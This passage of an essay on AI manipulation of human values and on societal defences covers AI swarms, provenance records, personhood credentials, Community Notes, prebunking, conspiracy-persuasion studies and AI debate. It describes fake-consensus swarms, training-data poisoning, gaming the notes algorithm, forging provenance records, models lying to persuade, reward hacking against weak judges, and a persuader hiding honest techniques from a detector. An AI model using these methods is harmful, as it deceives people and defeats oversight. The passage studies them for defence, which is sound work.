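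An advisor could also narrow Hannah's values without blocking anything. When people express a value as a simple measure, they can stop noticing what the measure leaves out, which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls "value collapse." For example, students and teachers who focus on grades may neglect curiosity. If the advisor recorded Hannah's concern for animals as opposition to battery cages and selected her news to match, she might never read about farmed fish.

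Some people would ask for a closed filter. Dai expects groups to reward loyalty to a cause with status, so once a few members use AI to protect their convictions, others will copy them to keep up. The researcher in the second exchange doubted that most people would go so far, because the opinions that earn status keep changing and a person with fixed values would fall behind. Many users say they want neutrality instead. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 percent of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence its users. But an advisor that chooses which messages deserve a warning will always have some influence on people.

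A filter locks in one person's values when no honest argument, however good, could get through and change their mind. To prevent this, Hannah should be able to see what the advisor has held back, read it anyway, and change the rules. The last is the hardest to guarantee. A manipulated Hannah would probably want to switch the advisor off, so the advisor has some reason to treat that wish as a sign of manipulation, but if it always does, she can never switch it off.

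As a compromise, the advisor could wait 30 days before carrying out a change to its rules, explain its objections during that time, and then obey. This would protect Hannah from changes she requested after one evening of persuasion or during a bad week. But a patient companion could outlast the 30 days, and a delay of many months would also make Hannah wait if she had read Ruth's letter and honestly changed her mind.

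## Epistemic security measures for a whole society

A personal advisor can check every message Hannah receives and still not know how many people really hold the views in them. People take their values partly from what others seem to believe, and someone with enough fake accounts can change that impression. Defending against this is part of epistemic security. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines epistemic security as a society's ability to reliably avert threats to the processes that produce and distribute reliable information. *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026) describes it as a collective ability to produce and use trustworthy information. Both reports are mainly about how democracies cope with crises such as pandemics, but people also rely on shared information when they decide what to care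 about.

### Faked consensus and AI swarms

Suppose Hannah's fellow volunteers have an online forum with 30 active members, 24 of whom think battery cages are a serious wrong. An operator adds 30 AI accounts. They chat about recipes and football for some weeks, and then each mentions, in different words, that it has moved on to other causes. Support for the campaign appears to fall from 80 percent to 40 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. Hannah's advisor could check every post and find nothing false except the writer's identity.

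*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) calls such a group of accounts a malicious AI swarm. The accounts have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared aim while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, and need little human supervision. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes swarms from older botnets and from sets of fake personas that people still largely direct.

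The deception works because agreement is normally evidence. If 30 people reach the same conclusion separately, Hannah has some reason to take it seriously, but 30 accounts with one operator should count as a single opinion. Schroeder and colleagues also assert that people update their opinions more on what their peers think than on evidence, but they do not test this, and their article is largely a forecast. Their main historical example is Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, which failed, at least as persuasion. One percent of users saw 70 percent of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. More recent influence campaigns have also struggled to find an audience. A swarm that spends months in a small forum would have less trouble, because the members already read one another's posts.

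Fake accounts could also mislead Hannah's advisor. Schroeder and colleagues point to the "Pravda" network, pro-Kremlin websites that copy the same articles across hundreds of domains. Very few people visit them, so they seem to be aimed at the software that collects text for training AI models. If several companies trained their models on such text, their advisors might all have the same false picture of what people think.

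Platforms can search for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. This caught simple bots that copied and pasted, but an AI swarm can vary its slang and posting times. A stricter detector would flag real protesters, who also post in bursts about the same thing. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want detection to make swarms more expensive and riskier to run, and do not expect it to stop them all.

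### Records of where content came from

The main standard for recording a file's origin comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Meta and Microsoft. A camera, editing program or AI image generator attaches a record of the file's origin and edits, and signs it with a cryptographic key. Other software can then check who signed the record and whether anyone has since altered it or the protected parts of the file.

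A valid record does not make the content true. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, that people still have to decide whether they trust the signer. A real photograph of a clean henhouse would pass even if the caption named the wrong farm.

The easiest way to evade the system is to remove the record, for example by taking a screenshot. OpenAI has started adding an invisible watermark to its images because a watermark can survive changes that destroy the record. Platforms also discard records. In a Washington Post test described in the AI Incident Database, reporters posted an AI-generated video to eight platforms, and none kept its record where users could see it.

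The news outlet Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms in 2025, and the platforms labeled only 169 of them. In Indicator's second audit, LinkedIn and Pinterest had the highest labeling rate, at 67 percent, while Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images. These were easy cases because Indicator used well-known tools and did not try to hide that it had. Someone who wants to deceive people can choose a generator that leaves no mark.

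Forgery is possible too. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) replaced the date on a signed image and changed the location on a photograph from a Google phone, and approved checking tools detected neither change. Someone else had got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate, but months later one widely used tool still reported the signature as valid. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence yet.

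Young and colleagues also worry about attacks that make real material look artificial. A farm could try to discredit a genuine video of its cages by getting it labeled as AI-generated. They recommend combining signed records with watermarks, and showing the public only high-confidence results.

Labels have a modest effect on what people believe. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans misleading posts with AI-generated images. Warning labels reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another. A label that said only "AI-generated" barely changed people's willingness to share the post. The researchers measured belief in the same session, so they did not test whether the doubt lasts.

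All those posts were misleading, so any extra doubt counted as success. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people a mixture of true and false posts, some with AI-generated images and some with ordinary photographs. Participants rejected false posts with AI images 84.9 percent of the time when the image was labeled and 82.1 percent when it was not. But those who saw labels were also more likely to believe false posts with ordinary photographs, and less likely to believe true posts with AI images. They seem to have taken the label as a judgment about whether the claim was true. Overall, they became slightly worse at telling true posts from false ones.

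None of this would help much in Hannah's forum, where the deception consists of short written posts. Young and colleagues note that paraphrasing can defeat text watermarks, which also work poorly on short passages.

### Proof that an account belongs to a person

A personhood credential lets someone show a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. *Personhood credentials* (2024) suggests that governments or other trusted institutions could issue them. An institution would check the person once, and websites would then check only that the credential was genuine. If each person could get only one credential, and a forum allowed one account per credential, someone would need 30 people's credentials to open 30 accounts there.

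The operator could rent credentials. If people lent theirs for $20 a month, thirty accounts would cost $600 a month, which a meat producer could easily afford, while a million would cost $20 million a month. Credentials would therefore protect a national debate better than they would protect one small forum. They also verify only the account holder, who could let an AI write every post.

Real people do not necessarily express independent opinions. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* describes influence campaigns in several African countries that use paid influencers, political consultancies and local recruits alongside fake accounts. The recruits are real people, so they would all qualify for credentials.

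*Personhood credentials* bases its case for credentials on an analysis of their design and does not measure their effect on manipulation. Schroeder and colleagues regard stronger proof of identity as one of the most promising ways to make mass manipulation expensive, but they list serious drawbacks. Millions of people online have no identity documents, biometric checks threaten privacy, and attackers can hijack verified accounts. Real-name rules would deter bots but endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. Letting people post anonymously after verification and periodically rechecking that the same person still controls the account would partly address some of these problems.

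### Corrections that need agreement across divides

Community Notes lets X users add corrections to misleading posts. A contributor proposes a short note, usually with a source, and others rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows the note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful, so majority support is not enough. Meta, TikTok and Google have adopted similar systems.

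Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain how the core of the algorithm works. It predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n*, from 0 for "not helpful" to 1 for "helpful," as

μ + i<sub>u</sub> + i<sub>n</sub> + f<sub>u</sub>f<sub>n</sub>.

The first two terms are the average rating on the platform (μ) and the rater's own generosity (i<sub>u</sub>). The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's, so it is large when both lean the same way. The algorithm estimates these viewpoints from past ratings. The remaining term, i<sub>n</sub>, is the note's helpfulness apart from its political appeal. It typically has to exceed 0.40 before X shows the note.

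Suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous (i<sub>u</sub> = 0), and two opposing camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1. Ninety raters in one camp call a note helpful, and ten in the other call it unhelpful. The values that fit these ratings are i<sub>n</sub> = 0.3 and f<sub>n</sub> = 0.5, so the note stays hidden despite 90 percent approval. If the ten opponents also called it helpful, i<sub>n</sub> would rise to 0.8 and the note would appear. (The real algorithm also pulls its estimates toward zero, which makes it harder for notes with few ratings to qualify.)

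The best evidence on the effect of notes comes from Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. They followed 40,078 posts in 2023, of which 6,757 received a public note. They compared each of these 6,757 with a mix of posts whose proposed notes never appeared, weighted to match the post's popularity before its note. In the 48 hours after a note appeared, the post gained 46 percent fewer reposts and 13.5 percent fewer views than the comparison. Over the post's whole life, reposts fell by only 12 percent and views by 5.5 percent, because much of the sharing happened before the note appeared.

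Other studies disagree about the size of the effect. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) mentions one analysis that found notes cut the spread of misleading posts by an average of 61 percent, and a later one by the same researchers that found no effect on engagement. All these figures measure how far posts spread, and a post that spreads less may still have convinced the people who saw it.

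The agreement rule also delays notes and keeps many from appearing. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites data from 2021 to early 2025 in which only 8.3 percent of proposed notes appeared, after an average delay of 26 hours. The system is weakest on subjects where people's values conflict. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), notes about scams and cryptocurrency fraud win agreement easily, while notes about elections and Gaza often fail because the two camps disagree about what counts as misleading.

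A group can use fake accounts to attack the rule itself. Its members could rate old notes so that some of them appear to belong to each camp, then all support the same new note. Using past data from X, Selvam and colleagues estimated that fewer than ten such ratings per note could push up to 10.7 percent of lower-quality notes over the threshold. They tested only the core formula, without X's other safeguards, and X has since added protections based on their work. Four of the researchers work on Community Notes for its owner, so they knew the system well but also had a stake in it.

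Truong and colleagues simulated hostile raters who tried to keep good notes hidden. When about 12 percent of raters consistently did this, no good notes appeared, because the hostile raters had shifted the consensus that the algorithm uses to identify unreliable raters. Real raters may behave differently, but a swarm could cheaply supply that many hostile raters. Personhood credentials would make both attacks more expensive, so the two measures are more useful together.

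### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, which human contributors still rate. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a 0-to-1 scale, neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes. The difference was nearly as large among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. Raters also described the AI notes as neutral and well sourced more often. X published 13 percent of the AI notes and 18 percent of the human notes, at least partly because it gave the AI access to posts later and the AI's notes received fewer ratings.

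AI has since become the main source of notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that a single AI writer, built by X's own Community Notes team, supplied 52 percent of the notes shown in June 2026. When this writer and someone else both proposed a note that stayed up, the AI was first 60 percent of the time. Notes shown each day rose by 86 percent in the year after X allowed AI writers. This reduces the shortage and delay that limited the effect in Slaughter and colleagues' data, though nobody appears to have repeated their measurement.

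The developers trained one of this note writer's models on what people had previously found helpful. Rewarding approval is risky, as Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob shows, but here approval has to come from people who usually disagree, so flattering one camp would not be enough. A note that left out an awkward fact to please both camps might still do well.

### Teaching manipulation techniques in advance

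Prebunking means showing people weakened examples of manipulation before they meet the real thing. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologist William McGuire, who compared it to vaccination in 1961. A 2010 review of many experiments by Banas and Rains found that the protection can extend to arguments the lesson did not cover. In one field experiment, researchers used YouTube ads to show about 5.4 million users 90-second videos on techniques such as scapegoating and false choices between two options. Unlike a public note, such a lesson doesn't require anyone to decide which claims are false.

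Two recent studies tested whether similar lessons protect people against AI persuaders. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), some participants played the part of a language model in training. They predicted words, imitated sample answers and chose the replies that would earn the highest reward, while learning how a model can become biased or manipulative. A control group watched a video on the history of AI. Afterward, an AI asked each of the 274 participants for a charitable donation, tried to get money out of them for no stated reason, or steered them toward a featured hotel.

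The tutorial lowered the odds of giving in by 42 percent, so if half of the control group had given in, about 37 percent of the trained group would have. The result only just reached statistical significance, and it combines all three situations, so some of the resistance was to an honest appeal for Save the Children. The tutorial may also have improved judgment as well as raising suspicion, because among those who paid, trained participants gave more to the charity and less to the AI that had no cause. But these subgroups were small, and the difference may be due to chance.

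In Orchinik and Rand's study, a short written warning produced a reduction of nearly half, or about two points on a 100-point scale. Such a warning is far easier to deliver to a whole population than a tutorial. They measured the effect immediately after the conversation, and Fan and colleagues tested people in the same session as the lesson. Neither result shows whether the protection would last a month, let alone the eight months Hannah spent with her companion.

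A manipulator can evade prebunking by using a technique the lesson didn't cover. Even a familiar technique may work if people enjoy it. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warnings about a flattering chatbot did not reduce its influence. Too many warnings could also do harm. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some attackers may welcome exposure, because people who learn that many accounts are fake may stop trusting real ones.

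### Honest-looking arguments and private conversations

The four measures mostly protect facts, identities and the appearance of consensus. The table applies them to five ways Hannah might come to care less about hens.

| Influence on Hannah | Measures most likely to help | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| A fabricated video of volunteers mistreating hens | Provenance records and public notes | Copies without a record, and views before a note appears |
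| Thirty AI accounts in her forum | Personhood credentials | Rented credentials and real people paid to post |
| A false figure in a popular post | Public notes | A true figure that tells only half the story |
| Ruth's letter | None | The whole argument |
| Eight months with the companion | Prebunking, slightly | Most of the influence |

Ruth's letter should get through, because it is an honest argument from a friend. But a dishonest argument can look honest. An operator could give a model only the true claims that favor one side and publish what it writes under a verified person's name. The records would be in order, contributors might find nothing to correct, and readers would see none of the tricks they had learned to spot.

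Private conversations are out of reach for a different reason. A note needs about ten ratings to appear, and only Hannah saw the companion's jokes. A provenance record would show Hannah that an AI had written them, which she already knew. Prebunking is the only one of the four measures she could use during the conversation, and it would have to teach her to notice that the companion was slightly warmer on some evenings than on others.

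Public measures could still help her indirectly. If the forum stayed genuine, the other volunteers would keep caring about cages, and one might ask why she had stopped coming. A manipulator who wanted to remove that concern from society would have to change each of them in private. This is slower than faking a consensus, but a company whose AI companion talks to all of them could do it.

### Who controls the defenses

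Each of these systems gives someone power over what other people see or who may speak. The institutions that issue credentials could deny them to critics. Platforms could apply labels to some users and not others, as participants in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' focus groups feared. A government could use swarm detection to dismiss real protesters as bots. Schroeder and colleagues consider letting openly labeled AI agents answer manipulation with accurate information. They call this perhaps the most dangerous countermeasure, because governments could use it to suppress dissent, and would allow it only with independent oversight and public criteria for what counts as manipulation.

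Their general answer is to judge whether accounts are authentic and independent, and to let others judge whether the posts are true. This keeps officials out of most arguments about values, but someone still has to decide how much coordination is suspicious.

Community Notes is a stronger reply, because neither camp can publish a correction without support from the other. A government that controlled its supporters' ratings would still need favorable ratings from its opponents. X also publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can check the result by rerunning the calculation. Selvam and colleagues found the weakness in the formula this way, but the openness also helps attackers.

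The company still has a good deal of power. It sets the threshold, decides who may rate notes and can change the algorithm. Its AI now writes about half of the notes that appear. Raters can reject those notes, but if the AI tended to overlook misleading posts that favored the company, human contributors would have to write the missing corrections.

Requiring agreement across a divide also protects whatever both sides already believe. The core formula places every rater on a single scale, which in practice roughly follows the division between left and right. Concern for farmed animals may not follow that division. If most people in both camps ate meat and disliked hearing about cages, the algorithm would treat their shared dislike of a note as evidence that the note was poor. This does limited harm while the system only adds factual corrections to posts. If platforms used the same rule to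 decide which moral arguments people see, a view that both camps rejected would stay hidden until people in both had changed their minds some other way.

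## Whether persuasion favors attackers or defenders

A defense that works against today's models may fail against later ones. This depends largely on the offense-defense balance, which is whether the same effort achieves more for manipulators or for defenders. Defenders seem to have a modest advantage on questions of fact, at least when people can hear an objection or find out later who was right. On questions of value, people usually have neither check, and whoever controls the conversation tends to have the advantage.

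### The case for attackers

Wei Dai argued in 2018 that it is easier to train an AI to manipulate people than to protect them. A manipulator's success is easy to measure, because a developer can ask people what they now believe or watch what they do. A meat producer could train an AI companion by scoring it on how many users cancel donations to animal charities, without specifying which tactics it should use. But to train Hannah's advisor, a developer would need thousands of conversations in which someone had correctly distinguished manipulation from useful discussion. Smith and colleagues tried to label subtle manipulation this way and could hardly agree with one another.

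Barnes describes a similar gap in *Risks from AI persuasion*. A developer can ask anyone whether an explanation convinced them, but needs an expert to check whether it is correct. In a comment on the essay, Dai called philosophy the worst case, because even experts have little idea what makes a philosophical argument correct.

People with simple, certain values are easier to defend than people with complex, uncertain ones, and Dai expected this difference to affect bargaining too. If AI systems with different owners eventually agreed to merge, the terms would reflect each side's earlier strength, which would favor the owners with simple values. But complex values may also offer some protection. A manipulator who weakens one of Hannah's concerns leaves the others in place, and her friendships with other volunteers might bring her back.

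### Early forecasts

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo speculated in 2020 that AI would shift the advantage to persuaders, but only gradually, because defenses would improve too. Earlier propagandists learned slowly from noisy results, whereas an AI system could learn continually from millions of conversations. Kokotajlo expected the largest ideologies to gain most, since their supporters had the money and data to build better tools. In a comment on Barnes's essay, Kokotajlo described a scenario in which, by 2026, propaganda was twice as effective as in 2020 and censorship cost a hundredth as much, even though there were no exciting chatbots.

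Barnes also gave odds on two other systems becoming feasible as early as the companion bot. The first, at 15 percent, was an AI that half of people would trust above other sources for days after talking to it, even though they knew it might lie. The second, at 30 percent, was an assistant that did so well on questions people could check that half of them would also rely on it for questions they couldn't, and would let it filter their news.

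The milder parts of these forecasts have been the most accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than expert human persuaders in text conversations. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that more than 700 million people use ChatGPT each week, mostly for information or practical guidance. The conditions for Barnes's assistant therefore exist, although nobody has shown that half its users trust it that far. Kokotajlo's 2026 scenario was less accurate about the means of persuasion. Chatbots have proved persuasive, but AI-generated advertisements had no clear effect on that year's US midterms. Nobody appears to have measured whether the largest ideologies have gained.

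### The case for defenders

Barnes's essay also argues from evolution that defenders have the advantage. Ancestors whom any stranger could talk out of their food would have left few descendants, so natural selection should have removed most of the easy ways for an untrusted party to manipulate people. The historical record fits this fairly well. The CIA's MKUltra program had little success in finding methods of mind control, and only about 5 percent of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. But people would have evolved defenses mainly against strangers. Barnes expects friends and partners to have much more influence, and after a few months Hannah's companion was closer to a friend than a stranger.

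Defenders have other advantages. Attention is scarce, so most manipulators never get a long conversation. A target can also close the chat, sleep on the decision and ask someone else, and an argument that depends on hiding something must still convince them afterwards. The person or system they ask doesn't have to be as clever as the manipulator. In simulations, a weak warden gave almost as much protection as a strong one.

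### Symmetric and asymmetric techniques

In *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation*, Davidson classifies persuasion techniques by how much they depend on the truth. Symmetric techniques persuade people of falsehoods almost as well as of truths, while asymmetric techniques work much better for truths. For example, flattery would be symmetric if it convinced 30 percent of listeners whatever the claim, and a step-by-step proof would be asymmetric if it convinced 60 percent when its conclusion was true but 5 percent when it was false. If persuaders could use only such proofs, people would become better informed as persuaders became more skilled.

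A detector could use this difference as evidence. Suppose it finds that a certain technique was three times as common in past arguments for false conclusions as in those for true ones. If half of the arguments a person meets are for false conclusions, an argument that uses the technique has a 75 percent chance of being one of them. If only a tenth are, the chance is 25 percent. The technique should therefore raise much more suspicion in a message from an unknown broker than in a letter from Ruth.

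Davidson imagines training a persuader and a detector against each other. Once the detector treats asymmetric techniques as a sign of honesty, the persuader gains by using them whenever it argues for something true. When it argues for something false, it has to imitate them, for example by offering a proof with a hidden gap. The outcome depends on whether persuaders improve at imitation faster than detectors improve at exposing it.

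The argument assumes that the persuader tries to win only the current conversation. A persuader that planned further ahead could avoid its best honest techniques so that the detector never learned to rely on them. The argument also leaves open how strongly people favor truth without a detector's help, which several experiments have tried to measure.

### Conspiracy theories, for and against

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, but the AI had argued only on the side of the truth. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested both directions in four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that aircraft trails contain chemicals that control behavior, and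 rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with an AI that had instructions to argue either for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. Fact-checks rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
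| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to argue accurately | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

When the models were free to lie, truth had no consistent advantage on average. In the first study, participants rated the AI that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative and its arguments as stronger. But truth produced large shifts more often. Arguments against a theory moved 16 percent of participants by at least 40 points, while arguments in its favor moved 7 percent that far.

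False beliefs were also easy to reverse. After the conversation, the researchers told misled participants what had happened, and a second AI rebutted the false claims. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended below its starting level. But this correction was close to ideal because it came immediately, included an admission of deceit, and covered every false claim. A manipulator outside a laboratory would not arrange such a correction.

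Instructing the AI to use only accurate arguments made it roughly two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories and left its ability to refute them almost unchanged. GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last study, mostly ignored the instruction to mislead and lowered belief by 14 points when it was supposed to raise it. Developers can therefore make a model more persuasive when it argues for the truth, but an attacker who chooses the model and writes its instructions can leave out that advantage.

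An AI can mislead people with accurate statements. Even the most accurate quarter of the conversations in which the AI argued for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 5 to 12 points. The AI could still select suggestive facts and leave out context.

Truth had a much clearer advantage in what people were willing to say publicly. In the last study, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory reduced the share who would post in support of it by 24 percentage points, while arguments in favor raised that share by at most about 9. People may worry that sharing a dubious claim will hurt their reputation. This caution could slow the spread of falsehoods, but it doesn't protect someone who, like Hannah, changes her mind privately.

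### Quizzes and track records

Conspiracy theories are hard for participants to check, so other researchers used questions with definite answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct quiz answers. For each question, a persuader argued for either the right or the wrong answer. People followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 88.6 percent of the time when it argued for the right answer and 45.7 percent when it argued for the wrong one.

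Part of that gap arises because people tend to choose the right answer anyway. On their own, they got 70.2 percent of the questions right. Claude's honest arguments raised this to 82.4 percent and its deceptive ones lowered it to 55.1 percent. Deception changed slightly more answers, but there were also more right answers to change than wrong ones. Honest arguments corrected a net 41 percent of the answers that would have been wrong, while deceptive ones spoiled a net 22 percent of those that would have been right. By that measure, honest arguments were nearly twice as effective, although this may only be because people were surer of their right answers.

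Deception also became less effective with use. With each further question, people's compliance with Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points, while their compliance with its right answers did not fall significantly. After people had confidently kept a right answer despite Claude's arguments against it, they followed its advice 60.5 percent of the time, down from 72.6 percent.

People can learn to distrust a bad advisor, but they may need someone to tell them the correct answers. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, an AI advised people on four reasoning questions and was either always right or always wrong. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each question. The AI then argued against a correct answer that the participant had given and felt sure about.

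| AI's advice on the first four questions | Gave up a right answer, with feedback | Gave up a right answer, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the AI's record did not reliably affect how well people resisted it. With feedback, people resisted an AI that had misled them, but they became very vulnerable to one that had always been honest. A patient manipulator could exploit this by first giving good advice for months. Hannah might have checked her companion's recipes and train times many times and found them correct, but she would have learned nothing from this about its influence on her values.

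In another of the experiments, human persuaders succeeded 65 percent of the time when they argued for a true answer and 33 percent when they argued for a false one. GPT-5 succeeded 78 percent of the time with true answers and 63 percent with false ones, a gap that could be due to chance. This may mean that stronger persuaders depend less on arguing for the truth, but the study was too small to establish that the gap was smaller for GPT-5 than for humans.

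### AI debate before a weaker judge

Defenders can try to increase the advantage of truth by giving every persuader an opponent. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a human or a weaker AI decides who is right. The proposal relies on the hope that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one.

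The early experiments gave mixed results, and they used people, or models that are now several generations old. Short debates in 2022 did not help judges. In 2023 and 2024, debates helped when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see, but much less when everyone had the same information. Researchers usually compared debate with a single advocate who argued for the wrong answer half of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) recounts that judges were less accurate with a single advocate than with a debate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds a finding from 2024 that judges were even less accurate when the single advocate was a stronger model.

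The most recent test with people is fairly encouraging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used obscure topics in science and technology on which about half of the participants started with a false belief. After people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a single advocate, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change small enough to be chance. Some of the gain from debate may not reflect better judgment, because people who became unsure and guessed would have reached 50 percent. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also supports debate, in a study of people with strong prior views about COVID-19.

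Accuracy rose further, from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, when Carro and colleagues combined several people's independent verdicts in a confidence-weighted vote. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not add to this gain. AI judges did worse than people. Debate helped GPT-5.2 but reduced the accuracy of Gemma 3, a small open model, from 72 to 48 percent, so someone who relies on a small model for advice might be worse off if it had to judge an argument between two stronger systems.

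Debaters can also use techniques that work whether or not their claim is true. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI systems debate who was guilty in detective stories with known solutions. They rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to influence how judges read the rest. Across 369 human judges, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used the tricks, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The study used only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the tricks in ordinary debates may be weaker. If both sides used them, the effects might cancel out, but an honest debater who refused to would be at a disadvantage.

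Rules can limit such tricks. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its solution. Without an opponent, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When a second copy criticized each solution, the judge remained reliable for much longer. But in early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing long critiques, because the judge favored long answers. The method worked once the researchers limited critiques to 150 words.

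A judge may need only one good objection. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. Debate helped in three pairs, and almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. An advisor might also be better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers to many factual questions, but when the disagreement is about how much a hen's pain matters, the judge has nothing to check.

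### Truth advantages without moral facts

Most of these experiments used questions with known correct answers, but nobody can look up the correct answers to questions about values. Even if there are moral facts, nobody receives the kind of feedback about them that taught Jones and colleagues' participants whom to trust. If there are no moral facts, good arguments about values can't be closer to an independent truth than bad ones.

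If truth has an advantage in persuasion, that advantage would still protect values to the extent that they rest on beliefs about the world. Good reasoning can also show Hannah that two of her values conflict, or that a principle she accepts has a consequence she would reject. But neither helps if she simply comes to care less.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) measured which answers models favored on subjective questions, which no fact settles, and then had the models debate them. The models were more persuasive when they argued for the answers they already favored. If that holds more widely, moral debate between AI systems could favor whichever values their developers had trained into them, and fair debate rules would not remove the bias.

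An anti-realist could look for a different asymmetry, between techniques that still work after someone understands them and techniques that don't. Ruth's letter is no less persuasive if Hannah knows exactly how it is meant to persuade her. The companion's warmth might lose its effect if she saw that it depended on avoiding one subject. But understanding a technique may not be enough to stop it from working, since Ibrahim and colleagues' warnings about flattery did not reduce its influence. Researchers could test this by changing people's priorities slightly, explaining precisely how they had done it, and measuring how many people returned to their original priorities. Costello and colleagues' corrections did something similar for beliefs and worked, but nobody appears to have tried it with values.

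### Persuasion by honest means

A persuader can also gain a great deal without misleading anyone. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to get people to act is to find something that really is in their interest and show them why. Market makers in finance earn money as intermediaries between buyers and sellers, and a persuader can likewise arrange deals between people and take a share of the benefit. Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who became powerful as the Democratic leader in the US Senate even though many senators disliked and distrusted him. He learned what each senator wanted, treated all 203 committee seats as possible trades, and gained influence over senators by getting them seats they preferred.

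An AI could use honest persuasion on millions of people at once. Binder therefore treats honest persuasion as a lower bound on how persuasive AI could become, and expects even that bound to be well above human ability. A manipulation detector would not flag this kind of persuasion, because it is honest.

Suppose an assistant knows that Hannah loves singing and is short of money. It finds her a choir that needs an alto and a well-paid weekend job, and mentions that a meat producer sponsors the choir. Both clash with her volunteering. She accepts, enjoys her new life, and a year later rarely thinks about hens. Everything the assistant told her was true, and each offer was good for her by the values she held at the time. This is not manipulation under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition. People's values have always changed with their jobs and friends, but here one company could arrange such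 changes for a whole movement.

Honest deals restrain the persuader, because it has to offer Hannah something she wants. But they can still leave everyone worse off if many people accept them. Suppose an AI offers each of a million people a deal worth $100, and the power it gains if they all accept will cost each of them $500. Accepting adds only a twentieth of a cent to a person's own loss, so each of them has good reason to accept. If everyone does, each ends up $400 worse off.

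Competition between AI systems could limit the share that any one of them takes. Binder considers a "guardian-angel AI" that would compare offers and negotiate for its user. It would help Hannah get a better deal, but it would often still advise her to accept if it served only her interests. Binder doubts that competition would stay even, since an AI that found slightly better deals could use the proceeds to find more.

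### Conditions that decide the advantage

Neither side has the advantage everywhere. Four conditions seem to matter most, and they apply to deception and manipulation more than to honest deals.

| Condition | Attackers lead if | Defenders lead if |
|---|---|---|
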